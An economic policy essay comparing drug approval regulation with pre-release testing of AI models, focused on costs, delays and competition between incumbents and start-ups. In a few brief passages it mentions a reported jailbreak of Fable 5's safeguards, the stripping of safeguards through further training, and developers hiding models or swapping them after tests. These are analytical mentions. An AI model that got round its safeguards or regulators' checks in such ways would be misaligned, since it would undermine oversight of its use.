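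Even a small company that could pay for a drug's trials may do better by selling the drug to a large one. Suppose a drug has a one-in-four chance of passing its last trials, which cost $100 million. If it passes, it will be worth $1 billion to a large company with a sales force and existing relationships with insurers, but only $700 million to the small company that invented it. Before the trials, the drug is then worth $150 million to the large company and $75 million to the small one, so both gain from a sale at any price in between.

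Even without the cost and risk of trials, the large company would value the drug more than the inventor does, so the inventor would still have a reason to sell. Trials matter mainly because they weaken the inventor's bargaining position. If no investor will put up the $100 million, the drug is worth nothing to the inventor unless it is sold, and a lone buyer can offer much less than $75 million. Competition among buyers would limit the inventor's loss.

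Patents make these sales possible. Without a patent, a buyer who heard an inventor describe a discovery might use it without paying. AI developers depend more on secrecy than on patents, so a start-up that could not afford compulsory tests might have more trouble selling an unfinished model than a small drug company has selling an untested drug.

A larger partner can also improve a drug's prospects. *Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission, cites evidence that small firms' drugs succeed more often when the partner has more experience of clinical development. But research spending and patenting tend to fall at drug companies that merge, and inventors from the acquired company become less productive.

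### Did approval stop entry or move it to an earlier stage?

Newcomers originate most new drugs under one of the strictest approval systems in any industry. Supporters of approval can argue that the critics are therefore wrong, because the system can't have closed the market to newcomers. The figures also fit a less favourable reading, in which approval only moved entry to the cheap stage before clinical trials. On that reading, thousands of small companies compete to make discoveries, and the few large ones that can afford the trials collect most of the reward.

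Small companies had 73% of the drugs in late-stage development in 2018, according to IQVIA, not far below their 84% share of early-stage research. This is evidence against the less favourable reading, which implies that small companies would be rare in late trials and at launch. Some of these projects may have had money from a larger partner, but small companies were still taking drugs into the expensive late stage. Their launches also rose while the basic requirement to prove safety and efficacy stayed in force, so that requirement alone cannot explain the earlier division of labour between small and large companies.

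The kinds of drug that small companies launch give some support to the less favourable reading. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Emerging Biopharma Companies* reports that more than half of the drugs they launched in 2018 were for rare diseases. Almost a quarter had won approval on a trial with no comparison group. Small companies also launched 56% of the drugs that used an abbreviated approval route in 2020–24, compared with 46% of wholly new drugs. Their share appears to be largest where the evidence needed for approval costs least, as the fixed-cost theory predicts. But they also market drugs for several common diseases, and rare diseases attract them for other reasons, including seven years of market exclusivity.

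Many small companies lose their independence soon after they succeed. Over a decade, 176 small companies launched 197 new drugs in the United States. The IQVIA Institute found that 69 of the companies had kept their drug and stayed in business. Larger companies had bought 58 and licensed drugs from another 21. The remaining 28 had undergone other changes, including some that had failed. The purchases totaled more than $171 billion, or about $3 billion each, so the founders and investors were rewarded.

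These later sales look like entrenchment, but the cost of winning approval can't fully explain them, because the small company had already paid it. After launch, a larger owner mainly adds a sales force, experience with insurers and money for more trials. Approval still plays a part, because a company needs those trials to get the drug approved for new uses, and IQVIA found that these follow-on approvals drive a drug's later growth.

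Counts of launches also give a drug with $50 million in sales the same weight as one with $5 billion, so they can't show whether the leading companies' share of sales has grown or shrunk. Small companies originally held the patents on 29 of the 100 top drugs in the United States in 2018, but many of those drugs may have reached the market under a larger company's name. There is strong evidence that requiring approval did not stop small firms from innovating, but much weaker evidence on whether it helped the leading companies keep their share of sales.

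### Buying a rival drug to end it

Large companies sometimes buy a drug so that nobody will develop it. Questcor had a US monopoly on one type of hormone drug through Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, argued that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge" to its monopoly.

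Cunningham and colleagues call such deals killer acquisitions. Suppose, for illustration, that an incumbent earns 100 from its drug and a start-up needs to spend 20 to finish a competing one. If the start-up brought its drug to market, each firm would earn 40, so the start-up would finish it for a net gain of 20. If the incumbent owned both drugs, it would earn 110, only 10 more than from its old drug alone, so it would not spend 20 to finish the new one. To avoid losing 60, the incumbent could buy the start-up for 30, which is more than the owners would make by competing, and shelve the drug.

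If finishing the new drug cost 5 instead of 20, the incumbent would still want to buy the start-up, but would then sell both drugs. A testing rule that raised the cost from 5 to 20 would lead the incumbent to abandon the new drug, even though the start-up could have afforded the tests. Compulsory testing could therefore reduce competition after a takeover without making entry unaffordable.

To look for killer acquisitions, the study compared drugs bought by companies that had a competing drug or project with drugs bought by companies that did not. It counted two drugs as competitors only if they treated the same disease in the same way. Before the purchases, both groups had progressed at similar rates. Afterwards, drugs whose buyer had a competing drug were 23.4% less likely to show any recorded progress in a given year, with a chance of about 13.4% instead of 17.5%.

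Several details suggest that buyers wanted to avoid competition. The effect was concentrated in markets with few existing drugs, where the buyer had most to lose. It was also larger when the acquired company had only one drug, so buyers were not just picking the best of several projects. Purchases of competing drugs clustered just below the price at which companies must notify the competition authorities. Only 22% of the acquired companies' inventors went to work for the buyer, so it is unlikely that buyers mainly wanted the staff.

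Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4% of the drug company acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They inferred this from statistical patterns and could not observe what buyers intended.

The European Commission's study looked for individual killer acquisitions among deals from 2014 to 2018, including licences as well as takeovers. Public records described the scope of 3,193 deals, of which 240 brought together closely competing projects. Simmons & Simmons' *Commission study on Killer Acquisitions in Pharma* reports that at least one of the competing projects ended in 183 of those 240 deals. Buccirossi and colleagues found no clear technical or safety reason in 89 of the 183. These 89 deals deserve investigation but are not proven killer acquisitions, because drug companies often end projects without publishing the reason. The study concluded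 that public information alone is rarely enough to establish whether a deal was a killer acquisition.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that stopping killer acquisitions would raise the share of drug projects that continue in development by more than 4%. But the overall effect on society is ambiguous. Some founders start a company because they hope a large one will buy it, so a ban on such purchases might lead to fewer new drugs. The same hope can also draw founders towards imitating an incumbent's product, because the incumbent will pay most to remove a product similar to its own.

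## What testing and delay cost an AI developer, compared with a drug company

Clinical trials account for more than half the cost of developing a new drug. Testing is probably a much smaller share of the cost of a leading AI model, but AI models go out of date within months, so waiting for permission could cost a developer more than the tests do. The cost of testing matters most to firms that build cheaply on someone else's model.

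### What a new drug costs

Estimates of the cost of a new drug differ partly because researchers count different things. The narrowest measure is what a company spends on one successful drug. A broader one adds spending on drugs that failed. The broadest also adds the return investors could have earned elsewhere during development.

Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, calculated the average cost of developing a drug from thousands of clinical trial contracts between 2000 and 2018. It was $173 million for the successful drug alone, $516 million including failed drugs, and $879 million including both failures and an 11% annual return on capital.

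Failures triple the cost because a company also pays for trials of the many drugs that are never approved. Phase 3 trials cost $89.3 million per drug tested. About 65.5% of drugs in phase 3 go on to FDA review, and the FDA approves 88.3% of those, so 57.8% of drugs that enter phase 3 are approved. A company thus spends $89.3 million ÷ 0.578, or $154 million, on phase 3 for each approved drug. Phase 1 costs only $7.1 million per drug tested, but just one in eight drugs that enter it is approved, so the cost per approved drug is $57 million. The FDA's public guide implies a lower success rate, which would raise the cost per approved drug further.

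Other researchers used different data. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, surveyed ten drug companies about 106 drugs. Wouters and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, describe an earlier estimate based on the 63 drugs from 2009–18 whose makers had published their costs. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* gives the results. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, calculated companies' research spending for each month a patient is in a trial and applied this to 38 drugs approved in 2019.

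| Estimate | Data | Cost per approved drug, with failures and return on capital |
|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | 106 drugs, company survey | Mean about $2.8 billion |
| Wouters and colleagues | 63 drugs, published accounts | Median $985 million, mean $1.34 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Trial contracts | Mean $879 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | 38 drugs, company accounts and trial records | Median $708 million, mean $1.31 billion |

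Outside researchers cannot check the survey behind the highest figure, and drug companies cite high development costs to defend high prices. The 63 drugs with published costs are fewer than a fifth of those approved in the period, and most came from small and mid-sized companies. Averages can also mislead, as when two unusually expensive drugs raised the mean in Mulcahy and colleagues' sample from $950 million to $1.31 billion. By the broadest measure, a typical new drug probably costs between $700 million and $1 billion to develop.

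Sertkaya and colleagues estimated that clinical trials made up 68% of the cost of developing a successful drug, 60.5% when the cost of failed drugs was included, and 53% when the return on capital was also included. Including the return on capital lowers the share because laboratory work comes first, so investors wait longest for a return on it. Simoens and Huys (2021) reviewed the literature in *R&D Costs of New Medicines* and found a similar range of 50 to 58%. These shares overstate the cost of regulation, since a company would run some trials even if no law required them.

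Applying to the FDA and going through its review cost $2.6 million, or 1.5% of spending on a successful drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) similarly argue in *An FDA for AI?* that most of the cost of approval regulation in general comes from the experiments a firm has to run beforehand, and little from the agency's decision.

### Small drug firms pay more for the same testing

Testing also seems to cost small firms more per patient. Mulcahy and colleagues found that an extra month of one patient's participation in a trial added $6,176 to research spending at the 20 firms with the largest research budgets and $8,501, or 38% more, at other firms. The difference between the largest and smallest fifths of firms was 81%.

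If that difference reflects economies of scale, a small firm has a second disadvantage, besides having fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a trial. But the estimate is based on firms' total research spending, so a small company that spends heavily on laboratory work and runs few trials will appear to have expensive trials. Small firms may also work on diseases that are costlier to study.

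The 20 companies that spent the most on research accounted for 81% of all patient-months in trials in 2019. Although small companies originate most new drugs, large ones do most of the testing. The sample covers only publicly traded firms, so it leaves out many start-ups.

### Years of testing and years of sales

According to Sertkaya and colleagues, an average of 5.8 years pass between the start of a drug's phase 1 trials and its submission to the FDA. Review adds another 16 months, for a total of 7.2 years. The median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI modelled mainly on how the US government certifies aircraft.

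*Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018* (2021) found that approved small-molecule drugs, the most common type, sold for a median of 14.4 years before facing direct copies. Trials and review together last half as long as this protected period, and review alone lasts 9% as long.

Testing also uses up part of a drug's patent term. The main patent lasts 20 years but usually leaves only 8 to 12 years of protected sales, according to *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model*. Companies often extend protection with further patents, for example on a drug's formulation, which helps explain why the median period before competition is longer than that.

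### What an AI model costs to train and test

In 2024, the most capable AI models cost over $100 million each to train. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027. The calculations here use $1 billion as a rough estimate of the cost of training a leading model in late 2026. That figure excludes research, failed experiments and most salaries, so testing would be a smaller share of the full cost than these calculations suggest.

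Automated tests are cheap to run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine sets of tasks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. Their software cut the time needed from weeks to hours. These tasks covered ordinary work such as coding and customer service. Tests for dangerous capabilities cost more, because specialists in biology or computer security have to design them and judge the answers, and some require trials with human volunteers.

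Developers rarely publish what they spend on such tests, so the budgets in this table are assumptions. Each entry is testing's share of the combined cost of development and testing.

| Development cost before testing | $1 million of tests | $10 million of tests | $100 million of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| $100 million | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| $10 million | 9% | 50% | 91% |

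Tests of a $1 billion AI model would have to cost about $1.5 billion to match the 60.5% share of drug development costs that trials account for. No plausible set of tests costs that much today. A $10 million test would add 1% to the AI model's cost. In the free-entry model, even a test that added 2% to fixed costs drove out no firms, so a 1% increase would be too small to matter.

A $10 million test would double the costs of a company that spends $10 million adapting an existing model. More firms may be in this position as training becomes cheaper. *Certified Safe* reports a forecast that a level of capability that cost over $150 million to reach in 2024 would cost $1 million by 2028. If the test still cost $10 million, its share of the combined cost of training and testing would rise from 6% to 91%.

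Failure also costs less in AI. A drug that turns out to be toxic or useless usually has to be abandoned, and the money spent on such failures triples the cost of each success. A developer can often change a model that fails a test and try again, which may take only some retraining, a second test and more time. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI voluntarily did something similar with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company measured how well the model could write working attacks on software, then reduced that ability before releasing the weights.

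### How quickly a model falls behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and gives the dates when leading models first reached certain scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a new high on 9 June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed it on 1 September, so Fable 5 led for at most 84 days.

Its successor, Fable 5.1, led for even less time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same September, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese article on recent releases. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 scored 58 on another Artificial Analysis index, while Fable 5.1 scored 53. By that index, Fable 5.1 was no longer the best model after less than a month.

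A model can keep selling after it loses the lead. The newsletter Out of Control put a model's useful life at 10 to 15 months. The table uses 12 months for time on sale, 84 days for time in the lead, and hypothetical waits.

| Wait before release | Share of 12 months on sale | Share of 84 days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 4% | 17% |
| One month | 8% | 36% |
| Three months | 25% | Over 100% |
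| Six months | 50% | Over 200% |

Delaying a model's release by about five weeks would take up the same share of its time on sale as FDA review takes of a drug's protected life. The delay would have to last six months to match clinical trials and review combined.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and expects to earn it back evenly over 12 months, at about $83 million a month. If newer models will make it obsolete on a fixed date, a month's delay costs the developer $83 million, about eight times the price of a $10 million test. At the 11% annual rate used for drugs, the developer also loses about $9 million in return on its capital.

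An incumbent whose previous model still brings in $70 million a month would lose $13 million in sales, while an entrant with no other product would lose the full $83 million.

But when a model becomes obsolete depends on when competitors can release theirs. If every developer has to wait a month, successors also arrive a month later, and each model leads for as long as before. The rule pushes back developers' release schedules once, when it begins, though they pay for extra capital on each later model. A rule does more damage to competition if some developers wait longer than others. Reviews of new drugs took longer for inexperienced applicants. If an AI agency likewise took an extra month to review models from developers it didn't know, a start-up three months behind the leaders would end up four months behind.

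### Who competes at the frontier now

Only a few companies sell the most capable models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. Many more developers make open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but most users choose models from just a few of them.

Open-weight developers are close behind the leaders. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier, according to Raschka. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The true gap may be larger, because leading developers can have stronger models they haven't released.

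The gap has narrowed a great deal since the early open-weight models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave Meta's open-weight model Llama-2-70B a combined score of 39.9 on a set of tests, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Moonshot's progress shows that a start-up can get close to the frontier. In October, its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index that Willison cites, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. Moonshot's previous model had already caused anxiety in Silicon Valley, according to the South China Morning Post (Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

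There is less evidence that a small American company could do the same. The best American open-weight model on 3 December was Ergo, from Amazon, one of the world's largest companies. It was 177 days behind the best closed model, nearly three months more than Kimi. A testing rule that delayed American developers but could not stop Americans from downloading foreign weights would widen the gap between Ergo and Kimi.

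Entry is expensive even without compulsory testing. In 2024, one advanced AI chip cost about $30,000, so 100,000 would have cost $3 billion. The $10 million assumed for a test would have bought about 330 chips. Investors valued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at $24 billion that year, which shows both that a newcomer could raise the money and how much it needed. Experienced researchers are also scarce, and American export controls limit the chips Chinese developers can buy.

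Leading developers can also try to prevent distillation, in which another developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. 佘 reports that American companies tightened their defences against distillation in 2026, and that some observers then doubted whether Chinese developers could keep up. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after those defences were in place.

This suggests that a test costing tens of millions of dollars would change little for companies trying to train a leading model from scratch, because the cost of training already keeps most of them out. Testing could do more harm to smaller developers that start from open weights. Carpenter and Ezell see reasons to think that a few large firms will dominate the industry, but add that better algorithms and improvements after initial training could let many smaller organisations take part. Those organisations would be less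 likely to have the resources for rigorous compliance and reporting.

*Certified Safe* treats the burden on small firms as easy to relieve with subsidies and extra help from the regulator, because its process would cover only the largest projects. Its own forecast of training costs casts doubt on this, since many small firms would eventually cross a fixed compute threshold as computing became cheaper. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this problem and recommends letting the regulator move the threshold, but raising it could exempt dangerous models that need less computing.

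Regulators may also find an industry with few firms easier to supervise. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best in such an industry, and *Certified Safe* also counts a small number of developers as an advantage. Neither recommends keeping newcomers out, but an agency short of expert staff would have a reason to prefer a few familiar applicants, even if no company had lobbied it.

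### Deciding what counts as a new product

A drug's molecule stays the same from its first trial to its last sale, but developers keep changing AI models. They can train a released model further, connect it to new tools or adjust its safeguards, and any of these changes may make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell therefore doubt that a regulator can easily say when a model has become a new product that needs approval.

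Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has the same base as Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released about three months earlier, and differs mainly in its later training, according to Maier. If regulators treated every such update as a new product, Moonshot would have needed two approvals within a few months. Anthropic would have needed at least four between June and early December, for Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. At $10 million each, those four would have cost $40 million.

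Leading developers would pay for more approvals than a start-up with one model, but they could spread the cost over far more customers. They could also save up small improvements for a single large release, while a start-up that needs to fix its first product quickly would find it harder to wait. If regulators exempted minor updates, incumbents could keep improving their approved models, while each entrant would still need approval for its first. Which updates lawmakers exempt may affect competition more than the price of a test.

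### Harms that nobody can list in advance

Drug regulators know most of the harms to look for. Researchers have long experience of measuring how often drugs damage the liver, for example. According to Carpenter and Ezell, nobody can estimate the probability of some possible harms from AI, and there may be others that nobody has imagined yet. They compare tests of AI with the stress tests that financial institutions went through before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

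Safety rules can be exact when the risks are familiar. *Certified Safe* describes a rule for commercial space launches that caps the expected number of casualties from certain hazards at 0.0001. The paper finds no reliable way to calculate such a figure for most AI risks. Standard AI tests also stop being useful within a few years, because new models solve nearly all the tasks, so a regulator would have to keep replacing them.

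This uncertainty makes the earlier cost estimates less reliable. A $10 million set of tests could become a $50 million one if the first results raised new questions. A rich developer can keep paying, while a start-up may run out of money before the regulator is satisfied.

### Use inside the company before release

An unapproved drug earns its maker nothing unless someone buys the rights. If a rule applies only to public release, an AI developer waiting for permission to sell a model can still use it for its own software and research, and may even use it to build the next model. Entrants could do the same, but leading developers would probably gain more because they have more researchers and computers. The wait would then cost the leaders less than the sales they lose.

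Such use is a safety concern because it happens before anyone outside the company has approved the model. Thieves could also steal the weights before release. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that a developer planning to exceed a compute threshold should need permission before it begins training. During training, the regulator would set requirements for the model, and the developer would plan a test for each one. After training, the developer would run the tests, and the regulator would decide where and how the developer could use the model.

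If developers had to get permission early, an entrant would learn much of what the regulator wanted before spending most of its money, which would reduce the risk of training a model it could not sell. But the entrant would have to hire compliance staff and satisfy the regulator before it had a working model to show investors. The proposal would also require strict security throughout training, which large companies can afford more easily.

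Any approval rule gives developers a reason to hide a model or swap in a different one after the tests. *Certified Safe* describes secret use of a model inside a company as especially hard to detect. An honest start-up could then go through all the required testing and delay while a less honest competitor avoided some of it.

### Can a developer rely on another model's tests?

A company that wins approval for a new drug gets some protection from copies even without a patent. *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* gives the minimum as five years in the United States, eight in Canada and ten in the European Union. AI developers would get no such right under the American proposals discussed so far, so a rival that passed the same tests could release its own model the next day.

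Whether an AI developer could rely on another developer's tests, as generic drug makers do, depends on how closely the new model resembles the one already tested.

If a company offers an open-weight model without changing it, a regulator could confirm that the weights are identical by comparing the files. Repeating tests of what the model can do would waste money. The company might still need to show that its own safeguards work, because it may monitor its users less carefully than the original developer did.

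A modified version is harder to judge because further training can remove safeguards or add abilities, so passing results for the original model don't prove that the new version is safe. Those results would be more useful if the first tests had used a version with its safeguards switched off. If even that version could not help with a biological weapon, for example, removing the safeguards from the released model would not make it much more dangerous in that respect. The regulator could then test only the effect of any added training. But a modifier may not have the original developer's detailed results, and Carpenter and Ezell note that companies that adapt models often lack the information and expertise to test them thoroughly.

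A company that trained its own model independently could not rely on any of the first model's test results, even if the two models scored almost identically on general tests, because similar scores don't show that they have the same dangerous abilities. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that a regulator would not count a nearly identical model as new. That would help later developers, but only if regulators could agree on how to measure similarity.

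Test methods are easier to share. Once a regulator and a leading developer have worked out how to test for a danger, later developers can use the same tasks and scoring rules. This would save them the cost of designing tests, though they would still have to run them. FDA guidance seemed to speed up approvals of heart devices in much the same way.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The closest evidence from software comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union law on the use of personal data that took effect in May 2018. Companies of all sizes had to meet new duties or risk large fines, but they did not need permission to release a product.

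*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimated that the EU's privacy law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store. In the quarters after the law took effect, the number of new apps fell by half.

Many apps have hardly any users, but developers often can't predict which ones will become popular, so a large drop in the number of new apps will also remove some future successes. Using a model of how apps enter the market and attract users, Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law would reduce both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The falls in the number of apps were measured mainly by comparing periods before and after the law, so other changes to the app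 store could explain part of them.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the companies that supplied more than 27,000 websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors in the European Union. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Much of that increase came from larger shares for Google and Facebook.

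By the end of 2018, the overall fall in supplier use and the rise in concentration had disappeared. The effect lasted longer among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. A study that stopped after a few weeks would have made the law look more harmful to competition than one that continued to the end of the year.

Both studies are a better guide to an AI rule that covers small developers than to one limited to frontier developers. An app maker with little revenue may leave the market over a cost of a few thousand dollars, while a company training a $1 billion model would barely notice it. The effect on website suppliers could apply more directly to AI. Websites chose large suppliers partly to reduce their own legal risk, and a bank or hospital might choose a well-known AI developer for the same reason, even if a smaller one had passed the same tests.

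## United States reviews of unreleased AI models in 2026

No federal law requires AI developers to test a model before release, but in June 2026 the US government forced one leading model off the market for 19 days. Another leading developer limited its new model to approved customers at the government's request. These episodes are the closest the United States has come to approval regulation of AI, and both restricted companies that critics expect such regulation to protect.

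### From voluntary review to a suspended model

According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the White House had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, but its attitude shifted after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April. Hassett made his comparison with drug approval in May. On 21 May, President Trump rejected an order on advanced models hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. Trump signed an order on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls it a scaled-back version of the May draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two nearly identical, so it is unclear how much the objections changed the order.

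The order created a voluntary review for developers. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The order says this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so it did not yet exist when the first dispute began ten days after the order.

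Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. To comply, the company switched the models off for everyone.

The order followed a report from another company. That company had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and told officials who had played no part in the earlier evaluations, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026). The Wall Street Journal traced the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials.

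Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government gave only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Sexton also found that the order did not result from any systematic finding that Fable was riskier than other models.

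On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Axios could not establish which changes had satisfied the department (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). According to Londoño's *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Fable 5 was more restricted when it returned because it passed more requests to weaker models.

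OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers in late June, after the government asked it to limit the launch. The request was not based on a published rule, but OpenAI had reason to comply after seeing what had just happened to a competitor.

### How reviews work now

Participation is still formally voluntary. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. On 3 December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the auditors will "monitor model safety".

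Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter requirements for auditors could bring it business.

In practice, officials may have more power than the order suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Londoño calls the present arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", because a company that refuses a voluntary test has reason to fear retaliation. Leading developers have still released models often. Anthropic alone released three more between the start of September and early December.

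### Who lost sales and who could have gained them

Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's capability index for at most 84 days. A 19-day suspension took up 23% of that time, compared with about 5% of a 12-month period on sale.

Anthropic's other models stayed on sale during the suspension, but a start-up would rarely have other models to sell. In the earlier example of a $1 billion model, a nineteen-day suspension would cost a developer about $52 million if it had no other product, but only about $8 million if it could keep selling an older one. A sudden suspension therefore favours incumbents over entrants in much the same way as a delayed launch, even when the suspended model is an incumbent's.

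Several competitors could have gained the sales Anthropic lost. OpenAI was still selling GPT-5.5, which Sexton describes as similar in capability to Fable 5. If customers switched to it, one leading developer gained at another's expense and the market became no more open. Smaller American developers could also have gained, since neither restriction applied to them. Foreign customers had a particular reason to consider Chinese models, because a US order had just cut off their access without warning. Axios noted at the time that Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models as good as Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model.

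No public data show whether any of these groups gained. Weekly usage figures for each developer in June and July would help, especially if they separated American and foreign customers. The suspension was a surprise, so a sudden change in usage after 12 June would probably result from it. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, and many of its users could return to the older Claude models they had used the week before.

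### A complaint from a competitor

Earlier theory described firms that raise their rivals' costs by supporting a rule that applies to everyone. A firm can also raise a rival's costs by complaining to officials, which costs the firm almost nothing, and the resulting restriction applies only to that rival.

Amazon develops models that compete with Anthropic's, but it has also invested in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it also stood to lose from the suspension. Its motive is not on the public record. Reports from other companies can also improve safety, because their experts may find flaws that the official testers missed.

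The main risk to competition is unequal access to officials. Amazon's chief executive could reach senior people in the administration, and Anthropic could negotiate with them for two weeks. Few start-ups could do either. Sexton asks whether officials would have issued the same order against GPT-5.5, given that Anthropic had already fallen out with the Defense Department. The defence secretary had designated the company a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In late June, an administration source told Axios that Anthropic had "worked positively with the government".

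The suspension fits poorly with Carpenter's theory that regulators go easier on familiar firms. Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch, and in that time official and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. This work did not prevent the suspension, although it may have shortened it.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. If officials adopt such a scale, a competitor will find it harder to present a trivial flaw as an emergency. But the companies drafting it are mostly incumbents, and they may choose measures that suit their own products and monitoring systems.

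### Rules that a newcomer cannot read

Makers of medical devices could often follow published guidance or a pioneer's example, but an AI developer that comes after Anthropic gets much less help. The NSA's threshold is classified, and the Commerce Department did not explain why it lifted the controls. The next company in the same position may therefore have to repeat the whole negotiation.

A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, and the order lets officials share their assessments where appropriate. These provisions are useful to a company that already has contacts in Washington and staff cleared to discuss classified results. A start-up may not know that its model is near the threshold until it has spent most of its money on training.

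The export order created another fixed cost. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer that could identify its foreign users might be able to keep serving Americans during a similar ban. Building these controls would cost a large company little per customer. Open-weight developers could not use them once people had downloaded the weights.

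Most small developers are probably outside the review for now, because their models are not good enough at hacking to qualify. A small company that caught up with the leaders would come under it, since the order's threshold depends on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's size.

Londoño opposes an FDA for AI and Sexton wants compulsory vetting, but both object to the lack of a clear process. Londoño thinks the current system is in some respects worse than formal licensing, because a licensing agency would at least have to give public reasons and hear appeals. A law could therefore help newcomers by making the rules predictable, even if it required more testing.

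### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) contains the proposals that Sacks dismissed as fixed costs. It also calls for developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

Sacks's objection applies more to the audits and the evaluators stationed inside companies than to the wait. The wait would limit the leaders' use of unreleased models in their own research, which is one of their advantages. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leader, and a follower that close could almost catch up if a 90-day wait delayed only the leader's next model, and by the full 90 days.

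The wait would apply mainly to leaders if "much stronger" means stronger than any model already in use. If it means stronger than the developer's previous model, the wait would also hold back a challenger that was improving quickly. The leaders would then stay in the same ranking, and each could spend less on competing without fear that another would overtake it. Incumbents would benefit from this even if the wait cost nothing to administer.

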